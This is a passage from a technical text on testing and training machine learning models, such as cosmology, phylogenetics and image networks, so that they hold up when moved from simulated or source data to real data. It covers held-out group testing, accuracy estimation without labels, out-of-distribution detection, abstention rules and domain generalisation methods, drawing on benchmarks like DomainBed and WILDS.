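| Hydrogen absorption, IllustrisTNG to SIMBA | R² | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Galaxy positions and velocities, IllustrisTNG to CROCODILE | Root mean squared error | 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.093 | 0.124 |

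The mass maps transferred well even though feedback changes them. A network that Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained on gravity-only simulations failed on the IllustrisTNG maps. Estimates of feedback strength did not transfer because the two suites define the feedback parameters differently, as *The CAMELS Multifield Dataset* (2021) explains. Estimates of Ωm from the properties of a single galaxy also failed to transfer in *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2022).

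Accuracy fell in the hydrogen test partly because SIMBA is harder. A network trained on SIMBA itself reached an R² of 0.89 for Ωm and 0.63 for σ8. The network trained on IllustrisTNG still did far worse on σ8, which it overestimated by about 9% on average. The researchers had already corrected one known difference, the average amount of light the hydrogen lets through. Without that correction, the estimates were severely biased.

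On CROCODILE, the network made a more dangerous mistake by greatly underestimating its uncertainty. Nagamine and colleagues divided each squared error by the variance the network had predicted for it. This ratio should average about 1, but it averaged 30 for Ωm and 25 for σ8, even without the three worst simulations for each parameter. A typical error was therefore about five times the stated uncertainty, and nothing in the output revealed this.

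A fair comparison tests a model trained on the familiar simulator and one trained on the new simulator with the same cases. Thakkar and Shah (2026), in *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*, did this for networks that decide whether a galaxy lies in a void, sheet, filament or knot of matter. On simulations from Astrid, a third suite, a network trained on IllustrisTNG scored 0.025 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained on Astrid. On IllustrisTNG simulations, a network trained on SIMBA scored 0.011 higher than one trained on IllustrisTNG. The best networks averaged only about 0.65, so for this task, changing the simulator mattered much less than the general difficulty of the problem.

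### When two simulators agree

The network trained on mass maps passed its test on SIMBA, but Ni and colleagues (2023) found in *The CAMELS project* that it gave biased estimates of σ8 on two other suites, Astrid and Magneticum, though it still recovered Ωm. Astrid's mass maps are more similar to IllustrisTNG's than SIMBA's are, so overall similarity did not predict where the network would work. Ni and colleagues suspect that it relied on a complicated feature that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA happen to share.

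Networks trained on gas temperature maps from one simulation suite, either IllustrisTNG or SIMBA, had failed on maps from the other, so Ni and colleagues trained a network on both. It did well on both suites but worse on a third, Astrid, though it still did better there than the networks trained on only one suite.

Success on a second simulator only rules out dependence on things the two simulators do differently. Nagamine and colleagues note that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid all tie the strength of galactic winds to properties of the whole galaxy or its surroundings, and that their developers tuned them to similar observations. The first-generation suites also share a box size and, according to *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026), cannot reliably resolve anything smaller than about 5,000 light years. If one of these shared choices is wrong,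 all the suites can agree with one another and still not match real observations.

Sequence simulators have the same weakness. If two programs both assume that positions evolve independently, a tree-building network will have similar accuracy on data from each, regardless of how dependence between positions affects its accuracy on real proteins. If both programs also use the same substitution model, comparing the results mainly checks for programming errors. A useful second simulator has to include a process that the first omits.

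Failure on the second simulator is also hard to interpret, because that simulator may be the less realistic of the two. Many CAMELS simulations use parameter values so extreme that the simulated universes look nothing like ours, so a model's errors on them may be larger than its errors on real observations. The developer can reduce this problem by reporting errors for plausible and extreme settings separately.

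### Holding out whole groups

With labelled data from several simulators, laboratories or species, a developer can hold out one group, train the model on the others, and test it on the held-out group. Repeating this for each group measures how well the model generalizes across the differences between these groups. An ordinary random split can't measure this, because it puts cases from every group in both the training and test sets.

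For the pneumonia networks described earlier, testing on a random split of patients from the first two hospital systems would have given an AUC of 0.899 and missed the fall to 0.641 at the third hospital. The gap almost disappeared when pneumonia was equally common in the first two systems, so random splits are most misleading when the group, here the hospital system, helps to predict the answer.

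Cases from one group also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Thakkar and Shah kept whole simulated boxes together because galaxies in a box share the same underlying matter. Their final test used 174,487 galaxies from 300 boxes, or about 582 per box. If the network's successes on two galaxies in the same box have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly

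n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of galaxies and m the number per box. With ρ = 0.05, the 174,487 galaxies are worth only about 5,800 independent ones. Thakkar and Shah avoided having to estimate ρ by resampling whole boxes when they calculated their uncertainties.

The right group to hold out depends on how people will use the model. If they will apply it to new genes from familiar species, the developer should hold out genes. If they will apply it to new species, holding out a single species may make the test too easy when a close relative remains in the training data, so the developer should hold out the whole branch of the evolutionary tree. The developer must compute any input scaling from the training groups only. A developer who uses the held-out groups to choose between models needs another untouched group for the final score.

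An average over a few groups can hide a large risk. Suppose a model is tested on five laboratories, each held out of training in turn, and scores 90%, 88%, 86%, 85% and 61%. The mean is 82%, but one laboratory is far below it, and five scores are too few to show how common such laboratories are.

### Estimates from unlabelled real data

Unlabelled real inputs come from the actual target, while data from a second simulator or another laboratory can only approximate it. Importance weighting, described earlier, uses these real inputs to reweight the errors on labelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume that the way answers depend on inputs has not changed.

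The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labelled real data is to average the model's confidence. If a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated on real data, the average probability it gives its chosen answers equals its accuracy. Networks are often too confident on unfamiliar data, so Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022 using labelled source data to set a confidence threshold. Suppose a network is right on 90% of held-out simulated alignments. The developer sets the threshold so that the network's confidence falls below it on 10% of those alignments. If confidence falls below the same threshold on 25% of real alignments, the estimated accuracy on real data is 75%.

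An estimate based on a model's confidence is good if confidence falls as much as accuracy does. On CROCODILE, the network's stated uncertainties did not grow to match its errors, so a method based on them would have missed most of the increase in error. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared versions of one language model saved during training, using perplexity, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. On familiar data, versions with lower perplexity tended to perform better (correlation −0.94). On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities, because the model had become more confident even where it was wrong.

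A second source of evidence is disagreement between models. If two classifiers give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so

disagreement rate ≤ error of model 1 + error of model 2

If two tree-building networks disagree on 30% of real four-species alignments, their average error rate must be at least 15%, because at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree. How often they agree doesn't put an upper limit on their error, because both may rely on the same shortcut and make the same mistakes.

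Developers turn agreement into an estimate of accuracy using a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues named accuracy on the line in 2021. When researchers plot many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line, usually after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that many shifts in image data show this pattern and researchers usually judge its strength by the R² of the fitted line. A developer who knows the line can predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

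Fitting that line requires target labels, but agreement between models sometimes follows the same line and needs none. The developer trains several models and measures how often each pair agrees on source data and on real data. Suppose pairs that agree on 80% of source cases agree on 60% of real ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of source cases agree on 75% of real ones. The line through these points is

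real = 1.5 × source − 60

A model with 88% source accuracy would then have a predicted real accuracy of 72%. This calculation leaves out the transformation, and it is valid only if accuracy follows the line the developer fitted to agreement.

### When source and target accuracy stop rising together

de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies*, found a case where a better source score went with worse transfer. They trained a network on Astrid to estimate Ωm from the positions of galaxies and their velocities in one direction. Its average error was 11.8% on Astrid and between 4.0% and 13.1% on simulations from four other codes. When they added each galaxy's stellar mass, the error on Astrid fell to 9.6%, but the range on the other codes rose to between 10.7% and 20.7%. The comparison slightly favours the first network, because the team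 dropped five extreme predictions from its scores and none from the second's.

The second network improved on one other suite, Magneticum. De Santi and colleagues warn that if they had used only Astrid and Magneticum, they could have concluded that stellar mass made the network more precise and more robust.

This is probably because stellar mass depends heavily on each suite's feedback recipe. Source and target accuracy rise together when models differ mainly in how well they learn a relation that holds everywhere, but a higher source score can come with a lower target score when they differ mainly in how much they use a relation specific to the source. The pneumonia networks also followed the second pattern. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a line fitted to one set of models to hold after the inputs or training data change.

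The line is also least useful for choosing among the best models. Source accuracy can separate a good classifier from a poor one, but it could not have shown which of the 50 retrained image classifiers described earlier would do best on pixelated images.

Newer estimators are more accurate but still rely on an assumption. *ALSA* (2025) reports an estimator based on a network's raw output scores that stayed within 10% of the true accuracy on every data set tested, while each competing method was off by more than 10% on at least one. The estimator remained accurate on some corrupted images even when true accuracy had fallen by more than 30%. *Entropic Projection Alignment* reweights the source data as little as possible to match chosen statistics of the real data, and reports target error estimates 30% to 70% better than earlier methods. It assumes that the shift affects only a few features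 and possibly the answers. A developer can test such an estimator on data from a second simulator, where the true accuracy is known.

### A few labelled real cases

A random sample of real cases with known answers needs no assumption about the kind of shift. If a model is right on a proportion a of n such cases, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

If a model gets 80% of 50 cases right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. At the same accuracy on 400 cases, the margin is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

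The formula is unreliable when measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model is right on all 50 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the model's true error rate could still be about 6%. A model with that error rate would get 50 cases in a row right about 5% of the time.

The sample must also represent the cases the model will be used on. Testing on fifty known trees from directed evolution experiments, for example, would reveal little about the model's accuracy on ancient divergences.

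Prediction-powered inference gets more precision from the same labels by combining them with predictions for many unlabelled cases. To estimate accuracy, let r be 1 if the model is right on a case and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be a prediction of r, such as the model's confidence. The estimate is

average of f over the N unlabelled cases + average of (r − f) over the n labelled cases

The second term corrects the first. Suppose a network's average confidence is 91% on 10,000 unlabelled real alignments. On 50 labelled alignments, its average confidence is 90%, but it is right on only 80%. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated accuracy is 81%.

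The margin of error is

1.96 × √(Var(f) / N + Var(r − f) / n)

With 10,000 unlabelled cases, the first part is negligible. The labelled cases alone have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If subtracting f reduces this to 0.10, the margin falls from 11 points to about 9, a margin that would take 80 labels without f. If f is mostly noise and raises the variance to 0.20, the margin grows to about 12 points. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) confirms in experiments that the benefit increases as the labels become easier to predict.

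The correction is essential. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared the method with treating predictions as true labels on several real tasks. The uncorrected intervals missed the true value in every task.

The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if they don't, the developer has to decide whether the accuracy should describe the unlabelled cases alone or both sets combined, and then adjust for the difference in inputs. Evaluating a policy is even harder. *PERRY* (2025) notes that there is no ready supply of unlabelled cases, so the developer has to generate both the sequences of states and actions and their returns.

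### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An average accuracy of 80% does not show which answers to trust. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to flag individual inputs that are unlike the training data. The simplest detectors test whether a measured property of the input falls within the range seen in training. Others use the network's confidence, or the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and its representations of the nearest training examples.

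A range check worked for one of the two quantities in the CROCODILE test. Of the 201 simulations, 46 contained more galaxies than any in the training data. When Nagamine and colleagues excluded them, the error in Ωm fell from 0.132 to 0.053, much closer to the 0.035 on familiar data. The error in σ8 fell only from 0.124 to 0.107, and a typical error was still more than four times the stated uncertainty. The remaining simulations had familiar numbers of galaxies, but the relation between that number and σ8 apparently differed from the one in the training data.

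More elaborate detectors can fail for a similar reason. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that most of them test whether an input produces unusual internal features or low confidence, rather than whether it comes from a new distribution. A network trained only to tell stars from moons may not learn to represent differences that don't help with that task, so the detector may be unable to distinguish two very different inputs. The best way to measure distance also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

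The share of inputs that a detector accepts also doesn't reliably indicate accuracy. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared this share with accuracy for 50 trained copies of a radar image classifier. The correlation was statistically significant on only one of four data sets, where it was at most 0.36.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 image classifiers and found that detectors worked better as classifier accuracy rose to about 76%, then worse as it rose further. Performance depended on the combination of detector and training method, so a developer has to test the detector again after retraining the classifier.

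A detector that uses only inputs cannot find a pure concept shift, such as background selection mimicking a selective sweep, because the inputs still resemble the training data.

### When to decline an answer

A model should decline to answer when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the effort of getting the answer another way. Suppose a wrong tree adds ten hours of later work, and a reliable likelihood program takes one hour to run. The network should then decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. For a robot, the alternative might be to stop or hand control to a person.

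That chance is hard to estimate on real data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes training a second model, the audit model, on a few labelled target cases to predict whether the original model is right. This can be easier than retraining the original. If the original model's reliability falls steadily as one feature increases, the audit model only has to learn that trend, whereas a flexible model retrained on the same cases may fit their noise and become overconfident.

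The developer should measure accuracy on the accepted cases separately, which leaves fewer labels. If a rule accepts 30 of 50 labelled cases and the model is right on 27 of them, its accuracy on accepted cases is 90%, with a margin of about 11 points. The rule also has to be specific to each quantity the model estimates. On the CROCODILE results, a sensible rule would accept the Ωm estimates for the 155 simulations with a familiar number of galaxies, but widen their uncertainties, and would reject every σ8 estimate.

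## Training a model to hold on distributions it has not seen

A developer who expects real data to differ from the simulations can train on several sources at once, such as different simulators, laboratories or species. The simplest way is to pool all the examples and minimise the average error, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation. If R_e(f) is the error of model f on source e, and the m sources are equally large, training looks for the model with the smallest

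(1/m) Σ R_e(f)

Training on pooled data from all the sources encourages a model to use any feature that predicts the answer on average across them, including features that will lead to wrong predictions on the target. Other training methods are designed to discourage the use of those features, but few have reliably beaten pooling when researchers tuned both with equal care.

### One stable feature and one spurious feature

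In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a small test, Colored MNIST, from images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in the first source, 90% in the second and 10% in the target.

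| Rule | Accuracy, source 1 | Accuracy, source 2 | Accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A model trained on the pooled data relies on colour, which is right 85% of the time on average. Using both features doesn't help, because colour is the stronger evidence in both sources and so determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree.

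### Minimising the worst group's error

Group distributionally robust optimisation divides the training data into groups and minimises the largest group error instead of the average:

max over groups g of R_g(f)

During training, the algorithm gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the largest errors.

The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If each source of Colored MNIST is a group, the colour rule has a worst error of 20% and the shape rule 25%, so training still selects the colour rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model that minimises the worst source error also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the source errors. Treating sources as groups is therefore much like pooling them in different proportions. But if the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, training selects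 the shape rule, because it is wrong on 25% of each group while the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of them.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested groups of this second kind in three datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, models must recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, models must decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test examples.

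| Data | Pooling, full training | Group-robust, full training | Pooling, stopped early | Group-robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, the networks fitted nearly every training example, including those in the rare groups, so the two objectives had almost the same solutions. Stopping early left some training errors, so the network had to accept more errors in one group to reduce them in another. Average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than with pooling stopped at the same stage. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image sets but did not help on MultiNLI.

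The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for the data the trained model is later used on. A simulator's developer can often supply these labels, but the training data must also include examples from every group. Phyloformer 2's original training data contained no misplaced gaps, so reweighting those alignments could not have trained the model to rely less on gaps.

A group may also have a large error because no model could predict its data well. If one simulator produces alignments too divergent for any method to resolve, training will concentrate on them and the model will do worse on the other groups. To prevent this, the developer can subtract an estimate of the unavoidable error from each group's error before taking the maximum.

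### Looking for a relation that stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation compares the sources directly. It looks for a representation of the input, Φ, on which the same final classifier, w, is the best possible one in every source:

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) for every source e

In Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps only colour fails this condition. A classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first source and 90% confident in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. A representation that keeps only shape meets the condition, because the right confidence is 75% in both sources.

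Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They multiply the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measure how fast each source's error would change if w changed:

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

A colour classifier fitted to the pooled data is 85% confident. Shrinking its output would reduce the error in the first source, and enlarging it would reduce the error in the second, so the derivatives for both sources add to the penalty. Both derivatives are zero for the shape classifier. With a large enough λ, the shape classifier has the lower total of error and penalty, even though it makes more mistakes on the training data. In the experiment, the penalised network did worse on the sources than a network trained on the pooled data without the penalty, but better on the target.

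The comparison works only if the spurious relation differs between sources. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, it would pass the test as easily as shape. Randomly splitting one simulator's output into two "sources" doesn't help, because both halves have the same relations.

Two sources can also be too few when there are several spurious features. Suppose the model sees two such features, A and B, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. Their averages when the answer is yes are as follows, and the signs are reversed when the answer is no.

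| Data | Average of A | Average of B | Average of A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Source 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Target | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Neither feature alone has the same relation to the answer in both sources, but their sum does. A classifier that uses the sum therefore passes the invariance test and is right 99.8% of the time on both sources, but it is right only about 8% of the time on the target. A third source in which A and B both averaged 1 would rule out the sum and every other weighted combination of the two.

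*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this for a model whose input is a linear mixture of stable and spurious features. Invariant risk minimization finds the right classifier if there are more sources than spurious dimensions. With fewer sources, it relies on spurious features, and some classifier that uses only those features has a lower training error than the right one. An image or an alignment could have thousands of spurious dimensions, but developers rarely have more than a few sources.

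Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a non-linear network can very nearly satisfy the penalty and still behave like a model trained on the pooled sources when the target is far from them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical form of the penalty can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than pooling.

Even when invariant training works, its gain over pooling can be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on a version of Colored MNIST where pooling did not collapse. With 500 training images, invariant training reached 72% accuracy on the shifted data and pooling reached 69%, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs. With 2,000 images, they reached 91% and 90%.

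### Changing the data or averaging the models

A developer who knows which feature is spurious can remove it from the data. Data augmentation applies a random transformation T to each training input and keeps the answer the same, so training minimises the average of

loss(f(T(x)), y)

In Colored MNIST, recolouring the digits at random would make colour useless for predicting the label, without any need to compare sources. Shuffling an alignment's columns during training would likewise make the order of positions useless. The transformation must preserve the evidence for the answer. Domain randomisation, the counterpart in robotics, varies the simulator's parameters instead of transforming its output.

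Training a model on examples where many different shortcuts fail can also make it less reliant on shortcuts the developer did not anticipate. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two image question-answering models on examples where common shortcuts give the wrong answer. As the training set included more kinds of shortcut, both models did better on kinds they had not seen, but their accuracy on ordinary examples fell, probably because some of it had come from shortcuts.

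Averaging several models is another option. An ensemble trains several networks and averages their outputs, which multiplies the cost of every prediction. Weight averaging instead combines the weights θ₁ to θ_K saved at K points in one training run:

θ = (θ₁ + … + θ_K) / K

The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. Supporters of this method argue that the averaged weights tend to lie in a flat region, where small changes in the weights barely change the error, and that a shift in the data therefore raises the error less. Both kinds of averaging can reduce errors that vary from one model to the next, like those of the retrained image classifiers described earlier, but they cannot remove a shortcut that all the models share.

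### DomainBed and the problem of choosing a model

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, many with reported gains over pooling. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared 14 training algorithms, including pooling, under the same conditions. Their benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each divided into domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, or wildlife photographs from different camera sites. They held out one domain as the target, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random settings for each method and target and ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

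No method beat pooling by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the gains was statistically significant. The pooled models also matched or beat most earlier published results, partly because they used a larger network. CORAL, which penalises differences between sources in the means and covariances of the network's internal features, had the highest average.

The researchers also compared ways of choosing among the 20 settings. One used held-out examples from the training sources, and another used examples from the target, which a developer would not have. The table gives results from the benchmark's first version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), which included nine of the algorithms. Each domain of Colored MNIST serves as the target in turn, so the Colored MNIST score averages two easy targets and one reversed one.

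| Method | Colored MNIST, chosen on sources | Colored MNIST, chosen on target | Seven collections, chosen on sources | Seven collections, chosen on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Group-robust | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Invariant | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

On Colored MNIST, some settings of invariant training worked much better than pooling, but a developer could not identify them from source data. On source examples, the colour rule is 85% accurate and the shape rule 75%, so choosing by source accuracy discards the models that ignore colour. Choosing the penalty strength λ this way favours a weak penalty.

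Holding out a whole source for validation did worse, although it seems closer to the real problem. The average for pooling fell by 3.2 points to 63.8%, and Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of those points. It has only three domains, so holding out one as the target and another for validation leaves a single source for training.

Newer selection rules have not solved this problem. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on two image collections, then tested it unchanged on two others. From 64 settings, the rule kept the 16 with the best ordinary source accuracy, then chose the one with the highest average accuracy on held-out sources minus the standard deviation between them. Compared with choosing by ordinary source accuracy, it gained an average of 0.1 percentage points in target accuracy, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did better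 on five of the 14 targets, by up to 2.7 points, and worse on nine, by up to 4.3 points.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes a table of results on four of the DomainBed collections. Pooling averages 59.8%, invariant risk minimisation 52.2%, and the best listed method for the same network 61.9%. Pooling with a different network also reaches 61.9%, so changing the architecture raised the average as much as using the best training method. Invariant risk minimisation trails pooling by almost 8 points in this table, but it trailed by less than 2 on the same collections in the 2020 results. Differences between two evaluations of one method can therefore be larger than the differences between methods.

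### Real shifts in WILDS

DomainBed's shifts are partly artificial, since few people need to classify cartoons with a model trained on photographs. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten data sets with shifts that arise in practice. Several are biological:

| Task | What changes between training and test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 455,954 |
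| Identify the perturbed gene from images of cells | Experimental batch | 125,510 |
| Predict a molecule's activity in laboratory tests | Molecular scaffold, the core structure | 437,929 |
| Identify animals in photographs | Camera location | 203,029 |

For all ten datasets, models trained on pooled data did considerably worse on the shifted data than on data like their training data. Training methods designed for distribution shift did not close the gap.

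WILDS does not show how often real shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues included only data sets where accuracy dropped. They rejected several others. In one, models predicted where proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA in new cell types, and the shift caused no appreciable loss. A new species or cell type is therefore a reason to test a model, but the model won't necessarily fail.

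### Why pooling may look too good

Pooling could outperform other methods on a benchmark because the benchmark lacks the problem those methods are meant to solve, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Many popular benchmarks show accuracy on the line, the pattern described earlier in which source and target accuracy rise together. A strong spurious relation that reversed or disappeared in the target, as in Colored MNIST, would break this pattern, so these benchmarks seem not to contain one.

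An average can also hide a change in how source accuracy relates to target accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks and found coherent groups of target examples in which higher source accuracy did not go with higher target accuracy, although it did across the target examples as a whole. Because they looked specifically for such groups, their result shows that the groups exist but not how often a user would meet one.

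*SpurBreast* (2025) is a collection of breast MRI scans sampled so that an irrelevant property tracked the label in training. When the property was the scanner's magnetic field strength, networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on validation data within a few passes through the training set, but only about 50% on test data. The vertical alignment of the image had the same effect. When the property was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed above 70%. Networks trained on comparison sets without these spurious relations performed consistently on new data.

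A scanner's field strength apparently leaves a mark throughout the image that a network can learn very quickly, whereas menopausal status is harder to detect. A developer can therefore look for dangerous shortcuts by training a network to predict each irrelevant property from the input, as Zech and colleagues did with hospital systems. If the network succeeds easily and the property correlates with the correct answer in the training data, the developer should collect or simulate cases without that correlation.

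### What pretraining changed

Most recent methods start from a model already trained on a very large and varied collection of data. For images, the usual choice is CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, typically on at least 400 million pairs. CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the label whose text best matches the image. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on their own labelled sources.

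In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning methods on five DomainBed collections. After removing target images that were probably mislabelled, they divided the rest by how closely the pretrained model had matched each image to its correct label before fine-tuning.

| Method | All images | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
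|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on pooled sources | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuning with weight averaging | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by 6 points on average. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 85.2% on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but rose from 33.2% to 39.0% on wildlife photographs, where the pretrained model was poor. Training on the source data strengthens only the features that separate the classes in that data, and nothing preserves the other features that the pretrained model could have used on the target. A newly added output layer can make this worse, because its first predictions are nearly random and cause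 needless changes in the rest of the network.

Training the output layer first and the rest afterwards recovered less than one point of the average loss. Methods that kept the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one did much better. MIRO, which keeps the internal features similar, reached 75.0%, or 77.7% when combined with weight averaging. Another form of weight averaging uses source validation data to choose which part of the training run to average. It did 2 points worse than the simpler form on poorly matched images, which Teterwak and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the sources.

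Poorly matched images are partly harder in themselves, since even training on the target domain gave only 75.8% on them. But CLIPood scored 19 points below target-domain training on these images, compared with 6 points below on well-matched ones. Fine-tuning on the sources taught the model little about images that pretraining had not prepared it for.

A pretrained model may also have already seen data like the target. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a version of CLIP trained on 57 million natural images, after a classifier had removed drawings and other renditions. It did much worse on renditions than models trained on unfiltered data, which means that much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having seen similar images. Such a model can still be useful, but its benchmark results are a poor guide to how it will perform on kinds of data absent from its pretraining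 data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the domains in the standard benchmarks are not well separated and may be too easy for large pretrained models.

### Choosing a training method

With one simulator, the developer should pool data from a wide range of settings and average the model's weights over the end of training, which adds almost no computation. Developers who know the spurious relation don't need to compare sources, because they can remove it directly from the simulated data. For example, if a tree-building network relies too much on gaps, the developer could realign each simulated set of sequences with a program chosen at random from several, so that the network trains on the same kind of tree with differently misplaced gaps. Invariant training could be worth trying if the developer can't remove the relation completely but can vary its strength between runs.

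With several simulators, pooling their data is still the best default. Group-robust training is preferable when the real data may consist mostly of a type that is rare in training and the developer can label which training examples belong to that type. It needs early stopping or strong regularisation, and the developer should report the worst group's accuracy along with the average. Two or three simulators are too few to rely on invariant training. Pooling may not be enough either, since the cosmology networks trained on two simulation suites did worse on a third. A few dozen labelled real cases may be more useful for choosing between trained models than for training, because the model that scores best on simulated data may not be the best on real data.

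A developer who has a large unlabelled collection of real data can pretrain a network on it, for example by having the network predict hidden letters in real sequences. The developer can then fine-tune the network on labelled simulations while keeping it close to its pretrained state. The evidence for this order of training comes mainly from images, so the developer should compare the result with the same network trained only on simulations. Pretraining would expose the network to real gaps and amino acid frequencies, but would not teach it how these relate to the phylogenetic tree, and fine-tuning could still teach it the simulator's version of that relation.

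The same collection also makes domain adaptation possible, often by training the network to produce similar features for simulated and real inputs. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), such matching often aligns spurious features, such as image backgrounds, rather than those that determine the answer. In the paper's three tests with strong spurious relations, some of these methods did worse than pooling.

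## Adapting a model with unlabelled real data: population genetics

Population geneticists train networks on simulated populations to find selective sweeps, detect gene flow between populations, or estimate the rate of recombination, the shuffling of DNA between the two copies of a chromosome. Every simulation assumes a demographic history (how population sizes changed and when groups split or exchanged migrants), which may be wrong. The simulation may also leave out background selection.

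Such mismatches exist even for well-studied populations. Song, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Approach Utilizing Domain Adversarial Neural Networks*, simulated genomes under the inferred history of people with northern and western European ancestry and described each region by 40 standard statistics. A simple classifier separated the simulated regions from real ones with an AUC of 1.0. When they assigned the labels at random, its AUC was about 0.5.

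### Reversing a gradient

The main method of domain adaptation in this field is domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed for images in 2014. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, called features. A predictor uses the features to answer the biological question and trains only on simulations, which have known answers. A domain classifier uses the same features to classify the input as simulated or real. It can train on both, because the developer knows where each input came from.

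Let L_y be the predictor's loss and L_d the domain classifier's loss. Each of these two parts adjusts its own weights to reduce its own loss. The feature extractor's weights, θ, change by the rule

θ ← θ − η (∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

where η is the step size and λ sets the importance of the second term. The minus sign before λ means that the extractor changes in whatever direction makes the domain classifier worse. A gradient reversal layer between the two supplies this sign. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.

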